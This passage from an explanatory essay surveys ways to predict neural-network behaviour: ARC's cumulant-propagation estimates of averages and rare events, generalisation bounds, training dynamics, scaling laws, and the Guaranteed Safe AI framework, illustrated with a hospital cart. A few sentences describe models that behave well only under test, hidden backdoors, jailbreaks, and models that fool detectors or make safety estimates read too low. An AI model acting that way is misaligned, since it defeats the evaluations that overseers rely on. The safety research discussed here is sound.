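2. Its error satisfies (G − A)² ≤ ε² × V.
3. It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, the method can use about as much computation as 10,000 runs, and its squared error must be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance. Averaging 10,000 random samples gives that squared error on average, so the first two requirements just match the performance of sampling.

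This version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the input into a context and a remainder. The explanation is fixed first, and the method must then estimate the average over the remainder for randomly chosen contexts. The error requirement applies on average across contexts. A 100-bit context has about 10³⁰ possible values, so no explanation of reasonable length could list all the answers.

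According to the principle, a good explanation exists, but the principle doesn't provide a way to find it. In a more practical version, a second procedure would track the network's training and build the explanation along the way, using compute proportional to that used for training. ARC thinks avoiding a catastrophe would easily justify even doubling the total compute.

The conjecture is not yet fully mathematical, because nobody has formally defined "mechanistic". It also only requires a mechanistic method to match sampling, because some networks have effectively random outputs. ARC hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling would do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit. That is a further conjecture, and it would matter most for safety.

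### Following a distribution through the layers

One can pass a description of all the inputs through a network, instead of passing the inputs through one at a time. The simplest description is the mean, or average value, and the variance, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean. These two numbers fully determine a normal distribution (the bell curve).

Take a small network with two inputs and the output

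y = ReLU(2 × ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)).

The inputs are independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, so ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The total entering the last unit has mean 2 × 0.399 − 0.399 = 0.399. Its variance is 4 × 0.341 + 0.341, or about 1.70, because doubling a quantity quadruples its variance. If this total followed a normal distribution, the average of y would be 0.744.

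The exact average is 0.646. The estimate is too high because the total adds only two lopsided terms, so it does not follow a bell curve very closely. In a wide layer, each total adds hundreds of terms, and if the weights are random, its distribution is usually much closer to a bell curve.

Cumulant propagation reduces the remaining error by keeping more than the mean and variance. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution in increasing detail. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances, along with the covariances that measure how pairs of units vary together. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and patterns involving three units at once. In a normal distribution (a bell curve), all cumulants of third order and above are zero, so these higher cumulants measure how far the real distribution is from normal.

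The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs. At each layer, it first applies the weights, which change the cumulants by an exact rule. It then approximates the effect of the ReLU and keeps cumulants up to a chosen order K. At the last layer it returns the means, without having run any input through the network.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) analyses the accuracy of cumulant propagation in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. If each layer has n units and the weights are random, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network gets wider. The amount of computation also grows with K, since n units have n² pairs and n³ triples. Wu and colleagues found a more compact way to store the higher cumulants and used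 it to prove that, for any fixed depth, cumulant propagation can match the error of sampling with n times less computation, up to a constant factor, once the required error is small enough. The proof covers only units whose rule is a polynomial, which excludes ReLU, but they expect the result to extend to it.

### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested their methods on ReLU networks with random weights, as networks have before training. With two hidden layers of 256 units each, sampling would have needed about 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations to match the squared error of their best methods. With four hidden layers, it would have needed 10 to 100 times as many, and slightly more in some cases. With eight, the methods did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. The methods also did poorly on narrow networks, and adding higher-order cumulants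 sometimes made the estimates worse.

The method loses accuracy with depth because it approximates again at every layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to Lᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. Sampling error does not grow with depth. Theory also helped them design the algorithm. They used it to predict that the error would stop shrinking with width if they left out two corrections, and it did when they tried this.

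To measure the errors, Wu and colleagues estimated the true averages from 2³⁴ samples, about 17 billion, which is far more than the compute limits on the methods they were comparing would have allowed. The theorem describes how the error shrinks as networks get wider, but it doesn't give the error for a ReLU network of width 256. Much of the evidence that the weight-based estimates are accurate at this size therefore comes from observation. Once people have checked the method on some random networks, they can reasonably use it on others of the same kind without sampling.

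The advantage also depends on counting arithmetic operations rather than running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often run slower than sampling, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise the code. They expect better code to close most of this gap.

### Rare events and training

ARC had earlier studied rare outputs of language models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about that research, reports that methods using a model's internals beat plain sampling, and that the team then moved to simple random networks to develop the theory.

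In those simpler networks, Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a rule that outputs 1 if the unit's total exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They compared cumulant propagation with drawing 5,695 random samples, which took about the same number of operations. If the true probability is one in 570,000, sampling returns zero about 99% of the time, and otherwise a figure at least 100 times too high. Always guessing zero would give a lower average squared error than sampling. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30% at that probability, and it beat the alternatives down to probabilities of roughly one in 57 million. For much rarer events, no method did noticeably better than guessing zero.

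The 17 billion reference samples are enough to check these results, since an event with a probability of one in 57 million would occur about 300 times. They are too few to check an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸, like the one for the three independent conditions, so people would have to trust the method for events that rare.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network by distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". They calculated the average difference between the two networks by cumulant propagation, instead of using samples as is usual, and adjusted the student's weights to reduce it. The teacher had 16 units per layer and the student had 8. The method worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation. This may be because the student's weights stop being random as soon as training starts, or because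 errors in the mechanistic estimate can push in the same direction at every step, whereas sampling errors tend to cancel over many steps.

Training this way is attractive because it could take account of events that never occur in the training data. Ordinary training cannot penalise a dangerous event so rare that no sample contains it, but a mechanistic estimate could still include the event if the weights make it possible.

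### From random weights to trained ones

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the most important departures from a bell curve are of low order, but training can make higher-order departures important too. Suppose a and b are each 1 or −1 at random, and c is their product. Any two of these are independent, but together they determine the third. A method that tracks only means and covariances would treat all three as independent. A trained network might rely on patterns involving many more units, and the number of possible patterns grows far too quickly for any method to track them all.

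ARC suspects that the method could work on trained networks if it were given information about which patterns to track, updated after every training step. ARC compares this to a proof by induction. The result for random networks is part of the base case, and the rule for updating the information would be the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, in which only the output weights were trained.

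Another difficulty is that Wu and colleagues assume normally distributed inputs, whose cumulants are known. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of questions that people ask a chatbot. Developers have only examples, and Wu and colleagues list this case as an open problem. Even for random networks, they don't know how to match sampling when the networks are very deep, or when the networks are narrow and the estimate must be highly accurate.

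### The chess test and the no-coincidence principle

Wu and colleagues use two chess-playing networks to illustrate how bold the general conjecture is. If it is right, someone with a record of how the networks were trained could estimate how often one beats the other without having them play. The estimate would be based on the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the two strategies.

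Chess would make a good test, because the rules are exact and anyone can check the answer by playing. About 2,500 games are enough to estimate a win rate to within roughly one percentage point, so a mechanistic estimate would have to be that accurate without using more computation than those games. The test also avoids the problem of unknown inputs, and success would show that the approach works on strategy learned by training, which random networks don't have. But Christiano expects that explaining a chess network will be about as hard as explaining a language model (*Returning to ARC*, 2026, and his replies to readers there). Wu and colleagues also propose simpler test cases, including the average behaviour of cellular automata. It might be possible to deduce an average for rule 30 over many starting rows, even if nobody can predict a single cell without computing every step.

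Christiano, who recently returned to ARC as its executive director, bases his optimism on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle. When a calculation gives a surprising result, such as simulated billiard balls gathering on one side of the table, people have almost always eventually found a reason. Christiano thinks the same is very likely true of neural networks. But judging whether a result is surprising requires knowing what chance alone would produce. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed wide random networks as a baseline for a computational version of the principle. According to Wu and colleagues, Dunbar and Aaronson studied how covariances decay with depth when the inputs are fixed and the weights vary at random. Cumulant propagation instead fixes the weights and varies the inputs at random.

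An explanation of a network may exist but be too hard to find. ARC is betting that explaining what a network has learned is not much harder than training it, though Christiano thinks this is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems far beyond human ability make its work obsolete. He says ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, such as those in AlgZoo, its collection of small networks for tasks like finding the second-largest number in a list. One reader replied that he had computed the accuracy of several AlgZoo networks from their weights, but his code was private. Christiano says the only way to find out how often a large model such as GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem is to give it the problems.

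Another reader of the post objected that a network's weights are not enough to determine whether its behaviour is what people want, since that also depends on people's intentions and circumstances. This objection applies however good ARC's methods become, because ARC wants to estimate how often a detector would class the model's output as catastrophic, and it accepts that a sufficiently capable model could fool an imperfect detector.

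Training a model to lower the estimate could also make the estimate less reliable. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small. Such training would favour weights that make the model safe, but also weights for which the estimate is too low, so the plan requires an estimator that stays accurate throughout the training. Wu and colleagues proved accuracy only on average over random weights, which does not guarantee accuracy on weights chosen by this training. A checker could catch a false step in a proof but might miss a false explanation, so people would have to trust the procedure that produced the explanation. ARC does not require explanations to be verifiable, because some facts about a network, such as an unlucky choice of weights during training, may have no short proof.

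## Predicting a network's behaviour from its design before training

Verifiers and mechanistic estimates both start from trained weights. A theory that started from the design could let people predict a network's behaviour before paying to train it. Researchers have proved many theorems of this kind, but some of the best known turned out, for different reasons, to be uninformative about the networks people train in practice.

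### Generalisation and the random-label experiment

A network generalises if it does about as well on new examples as on its training examples. The difference between its two error rates is the generalisation gap. If somebody picked a network before looking at any data, the gap would be easy to bound, because the training examples would be an ordinary random sample. But training selects a network that does well on those particular examples, so its error rate on them may be lower than its error rate on new ones.

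The classical remedy is a uniform convergence bound, which covers every network that training might pick. It is a number ε such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of training examples,

|error on new examples − error on training examples| ≤ ε

for all the networks at once. For a collection of N networks and m training examples, a standard calculation shows that this holds with

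ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2m).

With 1,000 networks, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, ε is about 0.011, so the two error rates very probably differ by at most 1.1 percentage points. But an architecture with 1.6 million weights of 32 bits each allows about 2^53,000,000 different networks, which gives an ε of about 19. Researchers call this bound vacuous because, although it is true, two error rates can never differ by more than 1 anyway.

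More refined bounds replace the count N with a measure of how flexibly the networks can fit data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed why this doesn't help. They trained a network with 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It correctly classified every training image and 86% of the test images. They then gave the training images random labels and trained the same architecture again. It matched every random label but correctly classified only 10% of the test images, which is no better than guessing. On a harder data set, another network learned 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

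A bound that depends only on the architecture, the training procedure and the number of examples gives the same ε in both CIFAR-10 experiments. To be true for the random labels, ε must be at least 0.9, so the bound cannot show that the gap for the real labels is only 0.14. Zhang and colleagues could not explain the small gap by regularisation either. Regularisation techniques discourage a network from memorising its examples, but two of them together raised the test accuracy only from 86% to 89%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* still addressed the same puzzle in 2026.

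After the random-label experiment, many researchers tried to tighten the bounds by considering only the kind of network that training actually finds. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested several such bounds on networks that recognise handwritten digits. Ten times as many training examples divided the test error by about 2.7, but multiplied the bounds by almost five. (The bounds behaved better when each training step used a larger batch of examples.)

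Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that no amount of narrowing helps for some networks and simpler classifiers. Even if the collection includes only networks that training produces and that err on at most 1% of new examples, every uniform convergence bound is at least 0.99. In a simplified example, every trained network is right almost everywhere but errs on 1,000 scattered inputs, which depend on its training data. For a given training set of 1,000 examples, there may be another network, trained on other data, that errs on exactly those examples. Its error rate is 100% on this training set but nearly zero in general. A uniform bound has to cover that network, even though training on this set would not produce it.

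The theorems about uniform convergence are correct, but here they weren't relevant to the network that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter add that their result doesn't rule out useful bounds for training with explicit regularisation.

Newer bounds rely on compression. A trained network that can be compressed to k bits is one of at most 2^k networks with such a short description. In the formula above, 8,000 bits and 50,000 examples give an ε of about 0.24 instead of 19. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) used compression to give the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) extended such bounds to LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, by counting tokens instead of whole documents as examples.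 *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derived bounds that become tighter as models and their training data grow together.

However, researchers calculate compression bounds from the trained network, so the bounds are not predictions from its design. They also concern how well a model predicts the next token of text similar to its training data. A model could predict such text well on average and still give dangerous advice.

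### Training beyond the stability limit

Training reduces the loss, which measures how far the network falls short of its objective. Each step of gradient descent moves every weight downhill by the slope of the loss times a step size η (the learning rate). Classical theory sets an upper limit on η.

Take a single weight x and the loss ½ax², a bowl with its lowest point at 0. The slope is ax, so one step changes x to

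x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x.

If the curvature a is 20, a step size of 0.09 multiplies x by −0.8 each time, so x goes from 1 to −0.8 to 0.64 and approaches the bottom. A step size of 0.11 multiplies x by −1.2, so x goes from 1 to −1.2 to 1.44 and moves further away. The limit is the step size η = 2/a, where the factor equals −1.

A network's loss depends on many weights, and it curves by different amounts in different directions. The largest of these curvatures is called the sharpness. According to a classical theorem, every step of gradient descent lowers the loss as long as the sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

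Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness while training many kinds of network with full-batch gradient descent, which calculates each step from all the training examples. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. At first the weights swung back and forth more and more widely, as they do in the bowl, and the loss jumped. But the loss then started falling again, with many small rises along the way, rather than growing without limit.

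Keeping the sharpness below the limit would have made training very slow. In one image classifier, the sharpness would have climbed from 6.3 to about 2,228 with tiny steps. Staying below the limit throughout would have required a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 training steps. With a step size of 0.16, training took 329 steps. The theorem is still true, but Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness and found that the theorem's assumption about it is false for networks trained at practical speeds.

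Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training survives. In the bowl the curvature is constant, but in a network it changes as the weights move. Let x be how far the weights have swung along the sharpest direction, and let y be the sharpness minus 2/η. In simplified form, each step changes them to

new x = −(1 + ηy) × x

new y = y + η × (α − βx²/2).

Here α measures how fast ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly the swings reduce it. While y is positive, the swings grow. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall, and when y becomes negative, the swings shrink. For example, if α is 2 and β is 1, y rises by 1.5η per step when x is 1 and falls by 2.5η when x is 3. A continuous version of these equations is equivalent to a standard model of predators and prey, whose populations also rise and fall in cycles.

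Damian and colleagues proved that an extended version of these equations tracks real training, assuming, among other things, that the loss is too sharp in only one direction at a time and that ordinary training keeps raising the sharpness. Nobody has fully explained why sharpness keeps rising in realistic networks. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) averages out the swings in the weights to derive an equation for their smoothed path. The equation accurately predicts the loss curves of several practical architectures, even when many directions are unstable.

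The derivation of this equation is informal, so the evidence for it is its agreement with actual training runs. The equation also covers only full-batch training, but engineers nearly always calculate each step from a small random batch of examples. With small batches, the sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value, let alone one that people can calculate beforehand.

### A wrong proof for a method that works

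Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, adjusts the step for each weight separately. It keeps a running average of the squared slope for that weight and divides each step by the square root of this average. When Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam, they reported experiments in which it trained faster than other methods, and they published a proof that it converges.

The proof concerned a learner that repeatedly chooses a number and faces a new bowl-shaped or straight-line loss each time. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. Kingma and Ba claimed that Adam's average regret per round shrinks to zero. Bock, Goppold and Weiß (2018), in *An improvement of the convergence proof of the ADAM-Optimizer*, found mistakes in the proof and showed that proving one conjecture would complete it. Akrout and Tweed (2021), in *On a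 Conjecture Regarding the Adam Optimizer*, disproved the conjecture but proved a modified version that can replace it for most common variants of Adam.

Reddi and colleagues had already shown, in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019), that the conclusion itself was false. In their counterexample, one large slope in one direction is followed by several small slopes in the other. For example, x might be limited to values between −1 and 1, with a slope of 3 in every third round and −1 in the other two. Over three rounds the slopes add up to 1, so the best choice is x = −1. If Adam's running average gives the latest squared slope a weight of 0.9 and the previous average a weight of 0.1, Adam divides the 3 by about 2.9, and the two slopes of −1 by about 1.3 and 1.0. In units of the step size, x moves down by 1.05, up by 0.76 and up by 0.97, so it drifts up to 1, the worst possible choice,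 and the regret grows by at least 2 every three rounds.

Kingma and Ba's proof that Adam converges was wrong, but Adam still worked well in practice. Reddi and colleagues chose the slopes in their counterexample to defeat particular settings of Adam, and real training data is not chosen that way. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) argues that the original method converges under suitable conditions. Even a correct version of the first proof would have had limited relevance to neural networks, because their loss is not bowl-shaped. Theorists were still working on Adam in 2026, when *Uniform a priori bounds and error analysis* cited proofs of both convergence and non-convergence. A machine checker would have rejected Kingma and Ba's proof, but people would still have needed experiments to find out whether Adam trains networks well.

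### Infinitely wide networks and the learning rate

Theory has been more successful at predicting how training changes with a network's width, the number of units in each layer. Theorists treat this number as infinite, as physicists do with the number of molecules in a gas, so that they can follow the statistics of the whole layer and ignore individual units.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes two such limits. In the "lazy" limit, each weight hardly moves during training, but the tiny movements together change the output a great deal. Training then becomes a linear problem that theorists can solve, and they can accurately predict the network's average error on new data. But the inner layers barely adapt to the data, and in most practical networks they have to. In the "rich" limit, theorists make the last layer's starting weights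 smaller, so the weights have to move further and the inner layers learn even when the width is infinite.

The rich limit can help engineers choose a learning rate for a large model. They usually find a good rate by trial and error, which takes a lot of compute at that size, and the best rate for a small model may not suit a large one. With Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, η, whatever the size of the slope. A unit with n inputs adds up the effects of n such moves, which tend to reinforce one another because all the moves are made to reduce the same loss. The unit's total therefore changes by an amount proportional to n × η, so a layer ten times as wide needs about a tenth of the learning rate to change at the same speed.

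The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, sets rules of this kind for every layer. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang and colleagues derived the rules for Adam and proposed tuning the training settings on a small model and transferring them to a large one. They trained transformers of various widths on Wikipedia text. With the standard rules, the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider, but with μP it stayed almost constant. They also verified the method on machine translation, image classification and larger language models.

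In this case, a derivation from the design saves many experiments. Researchers still have to try several learning rates on the small model to find the best one, and μP doesn't predict what the large model will learn. Simon and colleagues also point out that the theory describes networks as their width approaches infinity, and doesn't fully explain why the transfer works so well at the widths people use.

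### Scaling laws

Scaling laws also use small models to predict large ones, but researchers fit them to measurements instead of deriving them. A typical law is

L = A × C^(−b),

where L is the loss on new text, C is the amount of computation used in training, and A and b are numbers chosen to match a series of smaller training runs. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by about 0.89, and a hundred times as much multiplies it by about 0.79. Similar laws relate the loss to the number of weights and the amount of data. They have held over many orders of magnitude and guide how developers divide their budgets, but a fitted law gives no reason why the trend should continue.

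Simon and colleagues write that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent b. One popular suggestion, discussed in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), is that the pattern comes from power laws already in the data, such as the one that word frequencies follow.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers the first theory that predicts such an exponent for modern language models. It covers the case where the amount of training data limits the model. The formula uses two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as more of the preceding text is known. The researchers adjusted nothing to fit the results, and the predicted exponents closely matched those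 they measured by training two kinds of language model on two collections of text.

This derivation starts from measurements of the text and covers one kind of scaling law. Simon and colleagues still judge that no theory can reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings.

### Abilities that appear with scale

An accurate prediction of a model's loss doesn't directly show what the model will be able to do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They concluded that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities.

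Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sudden jumps might be a mirage caused by the way researchers score answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a score that counts only exact answers can jump while the probability of each correct token rises smoothly. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right, each with the same independent probability. Raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the success rate from 0.1% to only 2.8%, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the success rate to 35%.

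A smooth measure makes the jump less mysterious, but people often care whether the whole answer is correct. A computer program with nine correct tokens out of ten may not run. Predicting success on the whole answer requires a very accurate prediction for each token. If each token in a ten-token answer has a 95% chance of being correct but the forecast was 90%, the whole answer will be correct about 60% of the time instead of the predicted 35%.

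Critics also dispute how much the mirage explanation accounts for. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that in part of their analysis Schaeffer and colleagues set a very demanding threshold for what counted as a jump. Du and colleagues, as discussed in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that some abilities appear only once the training loss falls below a certain point, and that this threshold remains even with smooth measures. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve. That kind of jump doesn't depend on the scoring. If theorists can work out the minimum in advance, they can predict the jump from the architecture, though few of the abilities people worry about are defined as precisely as this task.

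Attempts to forecast performance on particular tasks have had mixed results. Lourie and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) that realistic changes to the data, the task or the experimental setup can alter the whole shape of the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that they found reliable scaling on as few as 39% of tasks. On some tasks, performance falls as models get larger, or falls before it rises. Careful scoring reduces these irregularities but does not eliminate them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also describes reliable prediction as an unsolved problem.

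*Small-Scale Experiments* also reports that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when their sizes and architectures differ. Researchers can therefore infer a model's abilities from those of another model with the same loss, but they still have to observe at least one model with that loss.

### Prospects for a predictive theory

Simon and colleagues make the most ambitious recent case that a scientific theory of deep learning is possible. They start from premises close to 1 and 2, that the equations of training are known and that researchers can record every weight at every step. They think the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information. They expect a theory resembling physics, which would accurately predict averages and other coarse quantities but not guarantee worst-case behaviour. They think such a theory could solve ten open problems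 within a decade, including how to predict scaling exponents and why some training methods work better than others.

They admit that theory currently has little influence on everyday practice, and that decades of work have not produced the theory they want. They respond that most sciences took decades to mature, and that researchers now have far more phenomena to explain and can test ideas quickly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long survey of the mathematics, describes how disconnected the existing theories are. One body of theory shows that a suitable network exists but not that training will find it, and another explains training best when networks are unrealistically wide. For large models, the survey finds a mixture of empirical laws and incomplete explanations.

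Even a successful theory of this kind would leave out much of what people want to know about an AI system. Simon and colleagues compare their project to physics. They compare the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology, which they consider the furthest from physics. Their equations describe quantities such as loss and sharpness, but questions about conduct often use concepts that nobody has a formula for, which is the difficulty noted earlier with premise 4.

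## The world model and the specification a safety proof depends on

For more than a decade, most home and office wireless networks relied on the WPA2 security standard. When a laptop joins such a network, it and the router exchange a few messages, called a handshake, to agree on a new encryption key. Researchers modelled the handshake mathematically and proved that an eavesdropper could not learn the key. In 2017, other researchers showed that an attacker within radio range could still read some of the traffic.

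The proof was valid, and the key did remain secret. But the model covered only how the two devices agree on a key, and left out the later step in which a device installs the key and starts using it. An attacker could make a device install the same key twice, which undermined the encryption without contradicting the proof.

Bentley's proof about binary search had a similar gap, but the missing fact was about arithmetic inside the computer. When a system acts in the world, the missing fact could be about anything the system affects. According to premise 2, a system's behaviour follows from its description and its inputs, but the inputs come from its surroundings, which also determine what its outputs lead to. The ACAS Xu proofs, for instance, covered what the networks advise but not how aircraft move, so they couldn't rule out collisions. To prove that an AI system won't cause harm, people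 need a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. They also need a specification of harm, to which premise 4 applies.

### The case for requiring proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only path to controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They claim that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems and define guardrails that limit what an AI system may do. They say people could require the system to supply a safety proof with every action it recommends, even if nobody understands how it works. In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that by "provable" he means the laws of physics make harm impossible, because no AI can break those laws, however intelligent it is.

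*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a more detailed and more cautious framework. Tegmark and Omohundro were among its 17 authors. Much of its case concerns the weaknesses of testing. Testers can find examples of dangerous behaviour but can't show that they have found them all. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release. A developer could also hide a backdoor, a secret trigger for bad behaviour, that is practically impossible to detect without knowing the trigger. A system that could distinguish tests from real use might behave well only in tests.

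Even an honest test record supports a prediction only if future conditions resemble the tests. A self-driving car might cover a million miles without a test driver intervening. If other drivers then learn that such cars always give way, and drive more aggressively around them, the record is no longer good evidence that the car is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to routinely change its surroundings in this way.

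They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, though a weaker one for proof, because engineers combine calculations with measurements of real materials and generous safety margins.

### A cart in a hospital corridor

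In the framework, a verifier checks an AI system, or each of its outputs, against a specification, relative to a world model. Suppose that an AI system chooses the speed of a delivery cart in a hospital corridor. The specification is that the cart must never be moving when it touches a person. The world model makes three assumptions:

- The cart starts braking within half a second of an order to stop, and then slows by at least 2 metres per second every second.
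- People always come into view at least 6 metres away, and the sensor detects them at that distance except in at most one encounter in a million.
- Nobody approaches the cart at more than 2 metres per second.

At 2 metres per second, the cart travels 1 metre before the brakes act and 1 metre while braking, which takes 1.5 seconds in total. A person can approach by at most 3 metres in that time. Together they close at most 5 of the 6 metres between them, so the cart stops in time whenever the sensor works. If the cart meets 1,000 people a month, the chance that the sensor misses at least one of them is at most 1,000 × 0.000001, or 0.001. The guarantee has the form

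if the world model holds, the probability of harm is at most p,

where p is 0.001 for one month.

The same calculation works for any speed v. The distance closed is at most

0.5v + v²/4 + 2 × (0.5 + v/2),

where the first two terms are the cart's movement and the third is the person's. A small program called a gatekeeper can reject any speed for which the total exceeds 6 metres, which limits the cart to about 2.4 metres per second. The system proposing the speeds could then be a neural network with billions of weights that no verifier could analyse. This is the main attraction of the approach, because it avoids the difficulties with premise 3 that arise when people try to prove things about large networks directly.

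Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Some of the levels are:

| Component | A low level | A middle level | A high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
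| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: human judges relying on intuition | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: a complete account of everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 4: a program that keeps generating new inputs to make the system fail | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

At the top level for world models, the specification has to hold in every possible world, so there is no world model. The top level for verifiers requires a proof short enough for people to check. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a strong guarantee needs a verifier of at least level 8, so they treat tests as a weak form of verification rather than as its opposite. The cart has a level 3 specification and a very strong verifier. Its world model is level 3 if experts have audited the assumptions.

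### When the world model may be wrong

The figure of 0.001 for p, the probability that the cart will hurt somebody, assumes that the world model holds. If q is the probability that the model fails during the month, the probability of harm is at most p + q. This is the same kind of sum as for the trusted base, which now includes facts about floors and pedestrians. The calculation gives p from the sensor's measured failure rate, but q has to come from experience. If there is a 5% chance that a wet floor will make the brakes weaker than the model assumes, the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.051.

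Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and that a system provably meets its specification relative to the model. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. The true probability of safety may be much higher, because an error in the model doesn't always cause harm, but the proof can't show that.

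### Physical detail

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can get strong guarantees about the physical world. He gives the example of the software that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but nobody proved that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80% or so. Developers of self-driving cars also use formal verification, but they can't prove that a car will never crash. Dickson concludes that proofs will at best cover rough approximations of what AI systems do in the world, over short periods.

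Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but says the model has to be sound rather than exact. A model that puts the temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, which means it allows for everything the real system could do and perhaps some things it couldn't. The third assumption about the cart is of this kind, because it sets a limit on how fast people move without predicting where they will go. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, by listing a wide range of possible actions and requiring the specification to hold for all of them.

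A wider range makes the model more likely to be sound but the system less useful. If people might run at 4 metres per second, the cart's speed limit falls from about 2.4 to 1.4 metres per second. If people might do anything, including stepping out in front of it, the cart can't move. Verification tools have the same problem when their bounds on a network are true but too loose to prove anything. In a comment on Ammann's response, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic of the framework who develops software-testing tools, called it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. His claim is too strong for a cart in a corridor but plausible for a system that talks to the public.

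Ammann also answers the point about short periods. An advanced controller can do almost anything, provided that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety. The verifier then has to check only the next few steps, and it hands control to the backup if they might make recovery impossible. The cart works this way, with its brakes as the backup. This works well when stopping is safe, but an aircraft in flight, for example, can't just stop.

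In many of the disasters that worry Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI system carries out complicated plans with high reliability. They also argue that if AI can be that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such a model might exist only as billions of weights inside the dangerous system, where nobody could audit it. An AI system might also succeed by reacting quickly to surprises instead of predicting them. The argument makes accurate models more plausible, but it doesn't show that people could build ones reliable enough for a proof.

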